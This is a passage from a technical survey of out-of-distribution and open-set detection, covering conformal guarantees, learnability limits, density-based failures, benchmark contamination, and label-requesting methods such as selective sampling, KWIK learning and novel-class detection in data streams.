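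If the developer doesn't know α, an overestimate is safe for any reasonable detector, meaning one that never accepts a larger share of the mixture than of the clean data. Using 20% in the example above would give an estimated false-acceptance rate of 47.5% instead of 5%, so the algorithm would choose a stricter threshold and raise more false alarms. On six standard datasets, overestimating α by one percentage point or less raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 percentage points. Liu and colleagues had not found a way to derive a guaranteed upper bound on α from the data. They suggested, among other options, inspecting a sample of the inputs, which amounts to asking for labels.

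The guarantee holds no matter how bad the detector is. If its scores were random, the algorithm would meet a 5% limit by rejecting about 95% of all inputs, known and unknown. But the guarantee assumes that future unknowns come from the same distribution as those in the mixture, so it does not cover a disease that first appears after the developer collected the data.

### Conformal tests limit false alarms

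Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, need only examples of known classes. They set aside n of these for calibration and give each new input x a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score no higher than x) ÷ (n + 1)

With 999 calibration images, a new image that scores above 19 of them and below the other 980 has a p-value of 20/1,000, or 2%. An image from the same distribution as the calibration images is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. A detector that rejects every image with a p-value of 5% or less therefore rejects 5% of known inputs on average. This is an exact version of the percentile rule that Bakhtiarvand and colleagues used for seizure recordings.

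The guarantee places no limit on false acceptances. A detector with random scores would satisfy it while accepting 95% of unknown inputs.

The limit on false alarms holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration inputs and a 5% cut-off, there is about a 9% chance that the detector's true false-alarm rate is above 8%. A hospital with one calibration set can't average over others, so Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values. These have a chosen probability, such as 95%, of being valid at all cut-offs at once for the calibration set that was drawn. In some of their experiments, using the stricter p-values led to fewer outliers being detected.

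Conformal p-values can also limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.1 × k/m, and rejects the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the expected share of alarms that are false at or below 10%, even though the p-values all depend on the same calibration data.

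In the earlier example with 950 known inputs and 50 near unknowns, the procedure would reject only about 6 inputs, 5 of them unknown. Alarm precision would rise from 40% to about 90%, but the detector would accept 45 of the 50 unknowns instead of 18. When unknowns are rare and resemble the known classes, requiring reliable alarms leaves most unknowns undetected.

Sharing calibration data causes more trouble when testing whether a batch contains any unknowns. Fisher's method combines the p-values of the whole batch, but an unlucky calibration set shifts them all in the same direction. For large batches with three times as many inputs as the calibration set, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time.

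### When detection cannot be learned

Neither guarantee limits both kinds of error. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether an algorithm trained only on known classes can keep both low. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grow, some algorithm approaches the lowest error that any classifier in a given family can achieve. It must do so at a rate that holds for every combination of known and unknown distributions under consideration. They proved that no algorithm can do this for all possible combinations unless every classifier in the family rejects the same inputs.

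The difficulty arises when some unknown inputs look exactly like known ones. Suppose all known inputs fall in a region A, while half the unknown inputs fall in A and half outside it. A classifier that accepts only inputs in A makes no errors on known inputs but accepts half the unknowns. Rejecting everything instead gets every known input wrong. If 10% of inputs are unknown, the first classifier has an error rate of 5% and the second 90%. If 80% are unknown, the rates are 40% and 20%, so rejecting everything is better. The training data contain no unknowns and look the same in both situations, so no algorithm can choose the better classifier in both.

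Fang and colleagues express the requirement as a "linear condition":

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_known + α min R_unknown

R_α is the error rate when a share α of the inputs is unknown, and each minimum is over all classifiers in the family. The condition holds if one classifier is best on both known and unknown inputs. In the example, both minima on the right are 0, but different classifiers achieve them. With α = 10%, the left side is 5%. For a single pair of known and unknown distributions, detection is learnable exactly when the condition holds for every α below 1.

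Detection can remain unlearnable even if known and unknown inputs never overlap. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that its members can divide into two groups in every possible way. If this number is finite, some larger set of points has a division that no member can produce. If the known and unknown inputs follow that division, the best choice again depends on how common the unknowns are. The theorem also assumes that, for any input, the family includes a classifier that rejects it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs its members can accept.

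Fang and colleagues find that, for fully connected neural networks and when there is no overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, and the result concerns what happens as training data grow without limit.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Similar impossibility results hold, because a ranking that suits one unknown distribution can fail on another. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, but that detection is learnable for images when the unknowns clearly differ from the known classes in both subject and style, as far unknowns do.

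The method of Liu and colleagues is consistent with these theorems because it uses an unlabelled mixture that contains real unknowns and a value of α supplied by the user. The algorithms that Fang and colleagues study have neither.

### Why density alone is not enough

Bishop proposed in 1994 to put a threshold on the density of the known data, and deep generative models made this practical for whole images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10 and measured the density of new images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

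The model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on photographs of house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher density, and each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the model gave a typical house number a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A model trained on pictures of clothing averaged 2.96 bits on new pictures of clothing and 1.83 on handwritten digits. Two other kinds of generative model made the same error. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than new house numbers.

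Nalisnick and colleagues explained the difference for a simplified version of Glow through the means and variances of the two collections and the curvature of the model. An example with 1,000 independent features that follow N(0,1) in the known data shows the effect of variance. The density is highest where every feature is 0, but almost no known input is near that point. For a typical known input, the squared features add up to about 1,000. If an unknown input has features with a standard deviation of 0.5, they add up to about 250. The logarithm of the density is a constant minus half this sum, so it is about 375 higher for the unknown input. A density threshold would therefore accept the unknown input, although hardly any known input has such small features.

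A perfect density model would not solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use Bayes' rule to show that the odds that an input x is unknown depend on the ratio

p(x | unknown) ÷ p(x | known)

A density model supplies only the denominator. In their example, known inputs follow N(0,1) and unknown inputs follow N(2,1). The correct density of the known data ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking inputs from low to high raises the AUROC to 0.92. A density model approaches that ranking if its mean is moved far below 0, though it then fits the known data very poorly. Which ranking is better depends on where the unknowns are. If they followed N(−2,1), ranking from low to high would have an AUROC of 0.08.

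Density also depends on how the input is recorded. If a measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere. If the developer records its square instead, the density is 5 at 0.01 and 0.56 at 0.81. A density threshold could then reject some inputs and accept others, although the inputs themselves have not changed. The ratio of two densities at the same input would stay the same, because squaring changes both by the same factor.

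Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real features. They fitted normal distributions to the features of an ImageNet network, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with an identity matrix. The fit to the known data got worse, and detection of unknowns improved at every step.

### Cleaner test sets and different rankings

Passive detectors have no general guarantee, so the evidence for them has to come from tests. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, showed that some apparent progress came from comparing new methods with poorly trained classifiers. They found a strong correlation between a network's accuracy on known classes and its ability to reject unknown ones. A well-trained ordinary classifier, with the maximum logit as its score, could match or beat specialised open-set methods. They also introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark, choosing unknown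 classes by how much they resemble the known ones and trying to avoid other differences between the images.

OpenOOD and its successor, v1.5, gave researchers common test sets and rules. For ImageNet, v1.5 treats NINCO and the hard part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark as near unknowns, and three other collections as far unknowns. It uses a separate set of unknowns for choosing a detector's settings.

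Shared rules don't help if the images are mislabelled. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers who built NINCO inspected samples from 11 popular sets of supposed unknowns and found ImageNet classes in all of them. In some sets, more than half the images showed known classes. If half did, a perfect detector that accepted 95% of known images and no unknown ones would have a measured FPR95 of 47.5%. A worse detector could score better by rejecting unusual pictures of known classes. These errors distorted the rankings of detectors.

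NINCO and ImageNet-OOD were built to remove this contamination, and people inspected every image in both. NINCO has 5,879 images. ImageNet-OOD has 31,802, which come from ImageNet-21K and are meant to differ from ImageNet only in class. Li and colleagues report that simple scores such as the largest softmax probability still tend to be among the best on these more careful tests.

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a transformer that classifies 91.5% of ImageNet images correctly. For each of seven test sets, the table gives the lowest FPR95 and the detector that achieved it.

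| Unknown images | Lowest FPR95 | Detector | Highest AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | ViM | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | Mahalanobis++ | 0.988 |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | NECO | 0.962 |
| Textures | 21.2% | Mahalanobis++ | 0.941 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 33.1% | ViM | 0.927 |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | NAC | 0.833 |

Seven different detectors came first across the 15 sets in the comparison, as the theory of Fang and colleagues would suggest. A developer therefore can't choose the best detector without knowing what the unknowns will be. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because the detector for each set was chosen using that set's own results.

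### The argument against using classifiers to detect unknowns

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and cleaner tests will not fix these detectors. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. Distances in feature space measure how unusual an input's features are, and softmax and energy scores reflect how the network would classify it. Neither gives the probability that the input comes from a different distribution.

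Their clearest example is a network trained on the CIFAR-10 classes airplane, cat and truck. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When dogs were the unknown class, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely.

For larger networks, they estimated how much of the error comes from such overlap. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given the features of both known and unknown images with correct labels, and tested it on new images from the same sources. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as error that no score based on those features could remove. This limit is only approximate. If unknown images formed a shell around the known ones in feature space, distance from the centre would separate them, but a linear classifier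 could not.

A second source of error is the uninformative directions that relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to cancel. Li and colleagues restricted Mahalanobis distance to the most helpful directions, chosen using the unknown images, and its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD images made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist, so a developer can't select the most helpful directions in advance.

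Scores based on the network's output fail in other ways. An ImageNet photograph with several objects can have more than one correct label, which makes the network uncertain even though the photograph is familiar. When Li and colleagues used such photographs as the known images and ImageNet-OOD as the unknowns, AUROC was only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about known images. The average FPR95 of four output-based scores was above 60% across 14 ImageNet networks.

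They report similar failures in text. In one case, their network classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The false-acceptance rate was above 95% on SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because SNLI uses the same three labels. Its pairs belong to known classes and only their source is new, so under the view of Zhang and colleagues, a detector should accept them.

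Li and colleagues then examined the usual remedies:

- Outlier exposure improved detection for most kinds of unknown but not for handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy on known classes, and on known classes with altered appearance the loss was more than 10%.
- An additional "unknown" class worked only for unknowns similar to its training examples. With keyboards and porcupines as known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as training examples of the unknown, a network could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
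- Bayesian methods measure how uncertain a network's parameters are. This uncertainty shrinks as known-class data accumulate, so in one experiment detection got worse with more data.
- Larger networks did better. But even with DINOv2, which learned from an internet-scale collection of images, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best practical score was well behind the oracle.

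The test of the additional class used only two classes of extra images. The remedy did help when van den Bergh and colleagues used a broader selection.

### The case for these detectors

Li and colleagues show that a classifier's features can lack the information needed to recognise an unknown class, but not that they usually do. The network in the dog example was trained on only three classes, one of which looks much like a dog. A network trained on 1,000 classes has to learn many more features, and some of these will help to separate classes it wasn't trained on.

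The best results on far unknowns are good enough to be useful. With EVA02-L, the false-acceptance rate was 1.2% for iNaturalist's plants and 5.8% for OpenImage-O. On ImageNet-OOD it was 18.8%, far below the average of over 60% for output-based scores, although that average includes weaker networks and other test sets. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally improves detection. The 5% error they report for DINOv2 corresponds to an oracle AUROC of up to 0.95, so its features contained most of the information needed for detection.

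A defender of passive detectors can also accept that softmax scores and distances are proxies for a probability that nobody can compute without knowing the unknowns. In practice, it matters how often these proxies fail on the inputs a system will receive, and three studies from 2026 show how much that rate depends on the test.

### Unknown classes inside ImageNet

Most test sets take their unknown images from a different source than the known ones, so a detector may succeed by recognising the source. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by looking for unknown classes among ImageNet's own 50,000 validation images. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had checked all their labels and assigned no ImageNet class to 2,597 of the images.

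Two annotators examined each of these images independently. They had a description from GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the ImageNet classes closest to the image according to a vision-language model, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label. A third annotator joined them to settle disagreements. They assigned 655 images to 522 classes outside ImageNet. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 images showed an ImageNet class, and the annotators excluded the remaining 980 as ambiguous.

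The 655 images form Fi-ImageNet-1k, and detectors perform badly on it. Across eight networks and 21 detectors, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%. EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. Sampling error is below 4 percentage points, too small to explain the gap.

The results partly support Vaze and colleagues. EVA02-L, the most accurate network, had the highest AUROC (0.84), and ResNet-50, the least accurate, had the lowest (0.74). But ConvNeXt-B and DINOv2 had different AUROCs (0.80 and 0.78) despite having the same accuracy (89.1%).

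For vision-language models, the choice of negative labels made a large difference. The table gives the average FPR95 over eight models.

| Negative labels | Average FPR95 |
| --- | --- |
| none, best output-based score | 77.8% |
| dictionary words far from the class names | 74.6% |
| close relatives of each class, listed by GPT | 58.6% |
| the true names of the unknown classes | 13.8% |

NegLabel normally uses words far from the class names, which helped little with these near unknowns. The last row shows that the models' features could separate most of these images from the known classes when the unknown classes' names were available for comparison. The method in that row is not a usable detector, because it requires those names in advance.

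The set is deliberately hard. Every image in it had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet, so 65% is not an estimate of how often a detector fails on ordinary unknowns. Some of the unknown classes may also have appeared in training. The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set, and if ImageNet's 1.28 million training images contain errors at the same rate, around 17,000 of them show unknown classes under known labels. Some networks may, for example, have learned from pictures of Denison barbs labelled as electric rays.

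### Recognising the collection instead of the novelty

As with ODIN, researchers often tune a detector or combine several scores using images from the same collection as the test unknowns. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the resulting improvement remains when the unknowns come from a different collection.

They split each collection of unknowns in half. In the usual test, they fitted a detector on one half and tested it on the other. In the stricter test, they fitted the detector only on the other collections and tested it on the same half as before. They started from a score with no settings, based on the distances from an image to all the class means. The table gives average AUROC over 11 networks for ImageNet and 6 for CIFAR-100.

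| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| one constant | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| weights for 13 measurements | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| weights for all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

Fitting weights for all the features seemed to raise AUROC on ImageNet by 0.098, but the gain was only 0.025 on a new collection. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 0.137 became a loss of 0.061. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's reserved validation set did not inflate the results, so that common practice is sound.

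Lee and Kang explain the loss geometrically. For each collection t, they take the vector Δ_t from the mean of the known images to the mean of the unknown ones, with distances adjusted for how much the features vary. A linear score fitted to that collection points along Δ_t. One fitted to the other collections points along their average direction, at an angle θ_t to Δ_t. The stricter test therefore reduces the separation between known and unknown by

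‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t)

If Δ_t has length 2, a cosine of 0.91 reduces separation by 0.18 standard deviations, and a cosine of 0.42 reduces it by 1.16. The average cosine was about 0.91 for measurements that hide which known class an image is near, such as its distances to all classes sorted by size, and about 0.42 for measurements that reveal the class. A fit to the second kind can learn, for example, that one collection of textures tends to land near a particular class, which gives no information about other unknowns. Over 274 combinations of network and measurement, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses. The formula assumes a linear score and equal covariances, so it applies only loosely to the neural networks also fitted in the study.

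The oracle of Li and colleagues also learns from the collection it is tested on, and the table suggests that much of an oracle's advantage comes from recognising one collection. A better passive score therefore could not close most of the gap between a practical score and the oracle. This supports their claim that the useful directions differ between kinds of unknown.

### A known class in the role of the unknown

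Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the opposite error to the one that NINCO corrects. On a collection of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, so it usually ranked documents labelled unknown as more familiar than known ones. The documents labelled unknown were memos, but memos were in both the network's training data and the detector's reference data for the known classes, so ranking them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed memos from both datasets and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

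Balachandran proposes a test for this error that needs no retraining. The test gives a warning if a classifier given the correct labels separates the known and unknown features almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.95) while the best ordinary detector stays below 0.65. In trials, it caught 18 of 20 deliberate errors and gave one false warning in 32 correct set-ups.

The test gave one warning across 24 standard pairs of image collections, for a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the unknowns. That pair is difficult, but no unknown class had entered the training data. Standard image benchmarks therefore seem free of this error, although the audit did not cover the large near-unknown sets for ImageNet.

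With the error corrected, Balachandran compared ordinary detectors with a classifier trained on labelled unknowns, much as Li and colleagues did with their oracle. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and house numbers as the unknowns, the classifier was ahead by only 0.001 in AUROC. On newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, it reached 0.88, while the best ordinary detector reached 0.60. An earlier version reported that this gap grows steadily as unknowns get nearer to the known classes, with a correlation of −0.79 between the gap and distance. Balachandran retracted that claim because the measure of distance was a detector's score. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035.

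## Asking for labels during use, before 2021

Labelled examples of an unknown class can greatly improve detection, as they did for Balachandran's newsgroup posts. A developer can't collect them before the class appears, but a system can request labels during use. Research on systems that request labels began separately from open-set recognition and initially aimed to learn the known classes from fewer labels.

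### Selective sampling

Unlabelled inputs are often easier to get than labels. Recorded speech is plentiful, for example, but labelling each segment is slow. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, therefore separated drawing an input from requesting its label. Their method, selective sampling, draws inputs at random but requests labels only for those in the "region of uncertainty".

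They define this region by starting with a family of possible rules and keeping the ones that agree with every label so far. An input is in the region if two remaining rules label it differently. Outside the region, all the remaining rules agree, so a label there would not eliminate any of them. This reasoning works only if the labels have no errors and the family contains the true rule.

Suppose measurements range from 0 to 1, and those above an unknown boundary are positive and the rest negative. If 0.3 is negative and 0.7 is positive, the boundary lies between them, so a measurement of 0.5 needs a label but one of 0.9 does not. If the measurements are spread evenly and the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere, each label requested inside this uncertain region shrinks it by a third on average. Starting from the full range, 18 such labels bring the region's average width below 0.001.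 Labeling measurements at random takes about 2,000 labels to reach that width, because most of them fall outside the region.

A neural network can represent far too many rules to list, so Cohn and colleagues instead trained two networks on the same labels. They pushed one to classify as little of the input space as positive as possible, and the other to classify as much as possible as positive. Their system asked for a label wherever the two networks classified an input differently.

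They tested this on predicting whether an electrical power system would be secure under a given load, where each label required solving a set of equations, which was slow. Every network started with 500 randomly chosen examples. With 300 more examples chosen by selective sampling, the error rate was 5.17%, compared with 5.47% when the extra examples were random. With 2,000 more, the rates were 4.21% and 4.82%. These gains are much smaller than in the one-dimensional example, although they selected the extra examples in a single batch, which is less efficient than choosing a few at a time.

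### How uncertainty misses an unknown class

A simpler method uses one network and requests labels for inputs where its output is not close to 0 or 1. Cohn and colleagues showed how this can fail. In their test, the positive inputs filled two separate triangles, and in one run the initial random sample contained no positive example from the triangle on the right. The network's output became close to 0 everywhere on that side, so the method requested labels only on the left. After ten rounds it still had not found the second triangle.

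An unknown class can go undetected in the same way. In the earlier example of two classes centred on 0 and 4, a classifier requests a label for a measurement of 2 but not for one of 10, which it confidently assigns to the second class. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) describes this fault in support vector machines, whose confidence grows with distance from the boundary.

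Comparing many rules does not help if they all make the same mistake. If every rule in the family places a single boundary somewhere between the two classes, they all assign 10 to the second class. A more flexible family might contain rules that disagree at 10. But Cohn and colleagues point out that with complex families, the region of uncertainty can cover all possible inputs until the learner has almost finished learning. Selective sampling then saves few labels.

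The requested labels can't be used to estimate how many unknowns the system misses either. The tutorial *Active Learning* notes that choosing the inputs closest to the boundary produces a biased sample.

### Knows what it knows

Selective sampling aims for a good classifier at the end of training, and allows mistakes on the way. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set a stricter goal for systems whose mistakes are costly. In their framework, called KWIK, every prediction has to be accurate unless the learner declines to make one:

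1. The environment picks a true rule from a family H that the learner knows.
2. The environment presents an input, which can be as unhelpful as possible.
3. The learner either predicts the output to within ε or answers "I don't know".
4. If it answers "I don't know", it observes the true output, possibly with noise.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. The probability of any inaccurate prediction during the run must be at most δ. The number of times the learner answers "I don't know" must also have a limit, which should grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. The guarantee holds for any inputs the environment chooses, whereas the conformal guarantee on false alarms requires future known-class inputs to resemble past ones.

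When the family is finite and the answers are noise-free, the simplest general method keeps a list of the rules that fit every answer so far. If they all make the same prediction for a new input, the learner gives that prediction. Otherwise it requests the answer and deletes the rules that were wrong. The learner deletes at least one rule after each request and never deletes the true rule, so it makes at most |H| − 1 requests.

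Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where a fight breaks out if one patron, the instigator, is present and another, the peacemaker, is absent. With three patrons, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the limit is five requests.

Suppose Ann is the instigator and Cal the peacemaker. On the first night only Ann is there. The two rules with Ann as instigator predict a fight and the other four don't, so the learner asks what happened and finds out that a fight broke out. On the second night Ann and Ben are there. Of the two remaining rules, the one with Ben as peacemaker predicts no fight and the one with Cal predicts a fight. The learner asks again, finds out that there was a fight, and has only the correct rule left, so it never needs to ask again after these two requests.

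A worse order of nights can force four requests, but never five, because the first request always deletes at least two rules. With ten patrons there are 90 rules, so the learner makes at most 89 requests. A learner that memorised the outcome for every possible group might need 1,024 requests.

The guarantee fails if the true rule is not in the family. Suppose Ann starts fights and nobody can prevent them. The first two nights go as before, and the learner again concludes that Cal is the peacemaker. When Ann and Cal come in together, it predicts a quiet night and is wrong. It never discovers the error, because it has only one rule left and makes no more requests.

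Li and colleagues assume that H contains the true rule, and leave the other case as an open problem. An unknown class violates this assumption if every rule in H assigns inputs only to known classes. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) calls the assumption a major limitation of the framework, and extends the framework to learners that can't represent the true rule exactly.

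Avoiding every mistake can also require many label requests. In one family of rules from the 2008 paper, each rule requires some subset of n yes-or-no conditions to hold. A learner that guesses "false" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need a number of requests that grows like 2^(n/2). For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with on the order of a million requests. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners that may make a fixed number of mistakes and try to request as few labels as possible.

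Noise raises the cost too. If the answer to the same question varies at random between yes and no, the learner can estimate the probability of yes to within ε after

(1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

requests. With ε and δ both at 0.05, this comes to 738 requests about a single kind of input.

### New classes in data streams

Research on data streams dealt directly with classes that appear during use. Masud, Gao and colleagues studied streams such as network connections and card payments in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints* (2009, journal version 2011). In these streams, known classes gradually change, new ones appear, and true labels arrive late. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains.

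Their method, ECSMiner, treats a single unusual input as weak evidence of a new class, since noise or a gradual change in a known class could also explain it. A group of unusual inputs that resemble one another is stronger evidence. The method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on each chunk of 2,000 labelled inputs and keep the best six. Each also stores a summary of its training data in the form of 50 clusters.
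2. If a new input lies well away from the stored data, put it in a buffer instead of classifying it immediately.
3. Compare each buffered input's average distance to its nearest fellow outliers with its average distance to the nearest members of each known class.
4. If at least 50 outliers are closer to one another than to any known class, declare a new class.
5. When a full chunk of true labels has arrived, train a new classifier on it and drop the worst of the seven.

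For example, if the nearest outliers to a buffered input are 1 unit away on average and the nearest known class is 5 units away, the input supports a new class. If the other outliers are scattered and 8 units away on average, it doesn't.

In the main tests, the method had to decide on each input before 400 more arrived, and the true label came after 1,000 more. The first stream contained about 490,000 network connections, each either normal or one of 22 kinds of attack. The second contained about 581,000 records of forest land in seven classes, arranged so that new classes appeared at random.

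The researchers compared ECSMiner with two combinations of a separate classifier and OLINDDA, an earlier novelty detector that recognises only one "normal" class. One used an OLINDDA detector for each known class, and the other used a single detector for all of them. The table gives the results with decision trees as the classifiers.

| Stream | Method | New-class inputs accepted as known | Known inputs flagged as new | All errors |
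| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network connections | ECSMiner | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Network connections | One detector per class | 13.2% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Network connections | Single detector | 96.9% | 0.03% | 6.7% |
| Forest land | ECSMiner | 0.2% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Forest land | One detector per class | 30.7% | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Forest land | Single detector | 70.1% | 0.2% | 8.5% |

The single detector missed nearly every new kind of attack, but its total error was only 6.7% because these attacks made up a small share of the connections. It added each new class to its model of normal data until the model was too broad to exclude much. ECSMiner missed far fewer new-class inputs on both streams, though on the forest data it flagged more known inputs as new than either alternative did. When it used a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of decision trees, it missed more new-class inputs: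 5.9% on the network data and 8.4% on the forest data.

These low rates apply to classes that arrive in large numbers. Masud and colleagues note that the method misses a new class if a chunk contains fewer of its inputs than the minimum needed to declare a new class. At a rate of 5 per 1,000, a new disease would contribute about 10 of the 2,000 scans in a chunk, well short of the minimum of 50. Lowering the minimum would catch smaller classes but cause more false alarms. The researchers also tuned the settings for good overall performance, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

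The method treats a class as new if none of the six current classifiers was trained on it. A class that disappears for long enough is therefore treated as new when it returns, even though people have already labelled many examples of it.

ECSMiner does not choose which labels to request because it eventually receives the true label of every input. Full labelling is realistic when labels arrive anyway, as with fraud reports, but not when a doctor has to examine each scan. Masud, Gao and colleagues (2010), in *Classification and novel class detection in data streams with active mining*, call full labelling impractical and introduce ActMiner, which requests labels for only some inputs. *Efficient Active Novel Class Detection for Data Stream Classification* describes a method that tracks the part of feature space covered by the known classes. The method treats an input inside this area as a possible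 member of a known class and an input outside it as a possible sign of a new class, so a near unknown inside the area has little chance of being detected.

### Open-world recognition

Open-set recognition ends when the classifier rejects an input. In *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015), Bendale and Boult added what should happen next. Their definition of open-world recognition has three parts:

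- a classifier that assigns each input to a known class or rejects it as unknown;
- a labelling process that gives the rejected inputs their true classes;
- a learning process that adds the new classes without retraining the whole system.

The last requirement was important in 2015, when training a neural network on 1,000 classes took five or six days. Bendale and Boult started from the nearest class mean (NCM) classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closest average feature vector. Adding a class only requires computing one more average. But NCM has no way to reject an input, and applying softmax to its distances again produces high confidence far from the training data.

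Their nearest non-outlier (NNO) algorithm gives class i a score that falls with distance from its mean μ_i:

f_i(x) ∝ 1 − ‖Wᵀx − Wᵀμ_i‖/τ

The matrix W transforms the original features so that distances separate the classes better. If the distance to every mean is at least τ, no score is positive and the algorithm rejects the input. Otherwise it chooses the class with the highest score. The full formula multiplies every class's score by the same constant, which doesn't change these decisions.

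Suppose two classes have means at 0 and 10 on a single feature, and τ is 3. An input at 2 scores 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 for the first class, so the algorithm accepts it. An input at 5 is 5 units from both means, so the algorithm rejects it. If people then label several rejected inputs as a third class with a mean of 5.2, the algorithm stores that mean and then accepts an input at 5 into the new class.

Since each class accepts only inputs within a fixed distance of its mean, a suitable τ limits open space risk. Bendale and Boult prove that some threshold reduces this risk to zero, but warn that the classifier may then recognise few or no new images of its own classes. They chose τ by treating some training classes as unknown. They considered only values that kept recall at 90% or more, because a classifier that rejects everything can still have high accuracy when many test images belong to unknown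 classes.

The experiment divided the 1,000 classes of the 2010 ImageNet competition into 500 known and 500 unknown ones. The system learned W from an initial 200 classes, which took 22 hours, and then added 100 classes at a time by computing their means, until it knew 500. The test included images from all 1,000 classes, and "unknown" was the correct answer for images from the 500 unknown ones. NNO's accuracy was almost 74% higher than NCM's. When the test contained only known classes, the two performed about equally well.

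Much of that gain arises because NCM can't label an image "unknown", so it gets every image from an unknown class wrong, and half the classes in the test were unknown. The 1-vs-Set machine is a fairer comparison because it can reject inputs, but it can't add classes, so the researchers compared it with NNO only before any classes were added. It did slightly better than NNO with 50 initial classes and worse with 200.

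The experiment also never used the images that NNO rejected in testing to teach it new classes. Bendale and Boult assume that people label rejected inputs, but they supplied perfectly labelled examples of each new class from ImageNet's training images. They argue that errors in testing would affect only the labellers' workload. That is true when the system wrongly rejects a known image, because a person can correct it. But under their definition, an unknown image that the system accepts never reaches a labeller. If most images of a new class look like a known one, the system may collect too few examples to learn the new class, or learn only from its least typical members.

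### Active anomaly discovery

Labels can also change which inputs a detector ranks as most unusual. Anomaly detectors look for statistical outliers, but an analyst may not care about all of them. For example, a large nightly backup is a harmless outlier in a company's network traffic, while an intruder's activity may not stand out. *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2016) proposed Active Anomaly Discovery (AAD) to reduce this mismatch. AAD combines the scores of many simple detectors and shows the analyst the input with the highest total. The analyst only has to label it as an anomaly or as normal, and AAD then adjusts the detectors' weights according to the label.

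Suppose one detector measures the amount of traffic and another measures how unusual the destination is. A backup scores 9 and 1, and an intrusion scores 2 and 7. With equal weights the totals are 10 and 9, so the analyst sees the backup first and labels it normal. If the method then halves the weight of the first detector, the totals become 5.5 and 8, and the intrusion moves to the top. Other backups also move down the list, so one label can prevent many similar false alarms.

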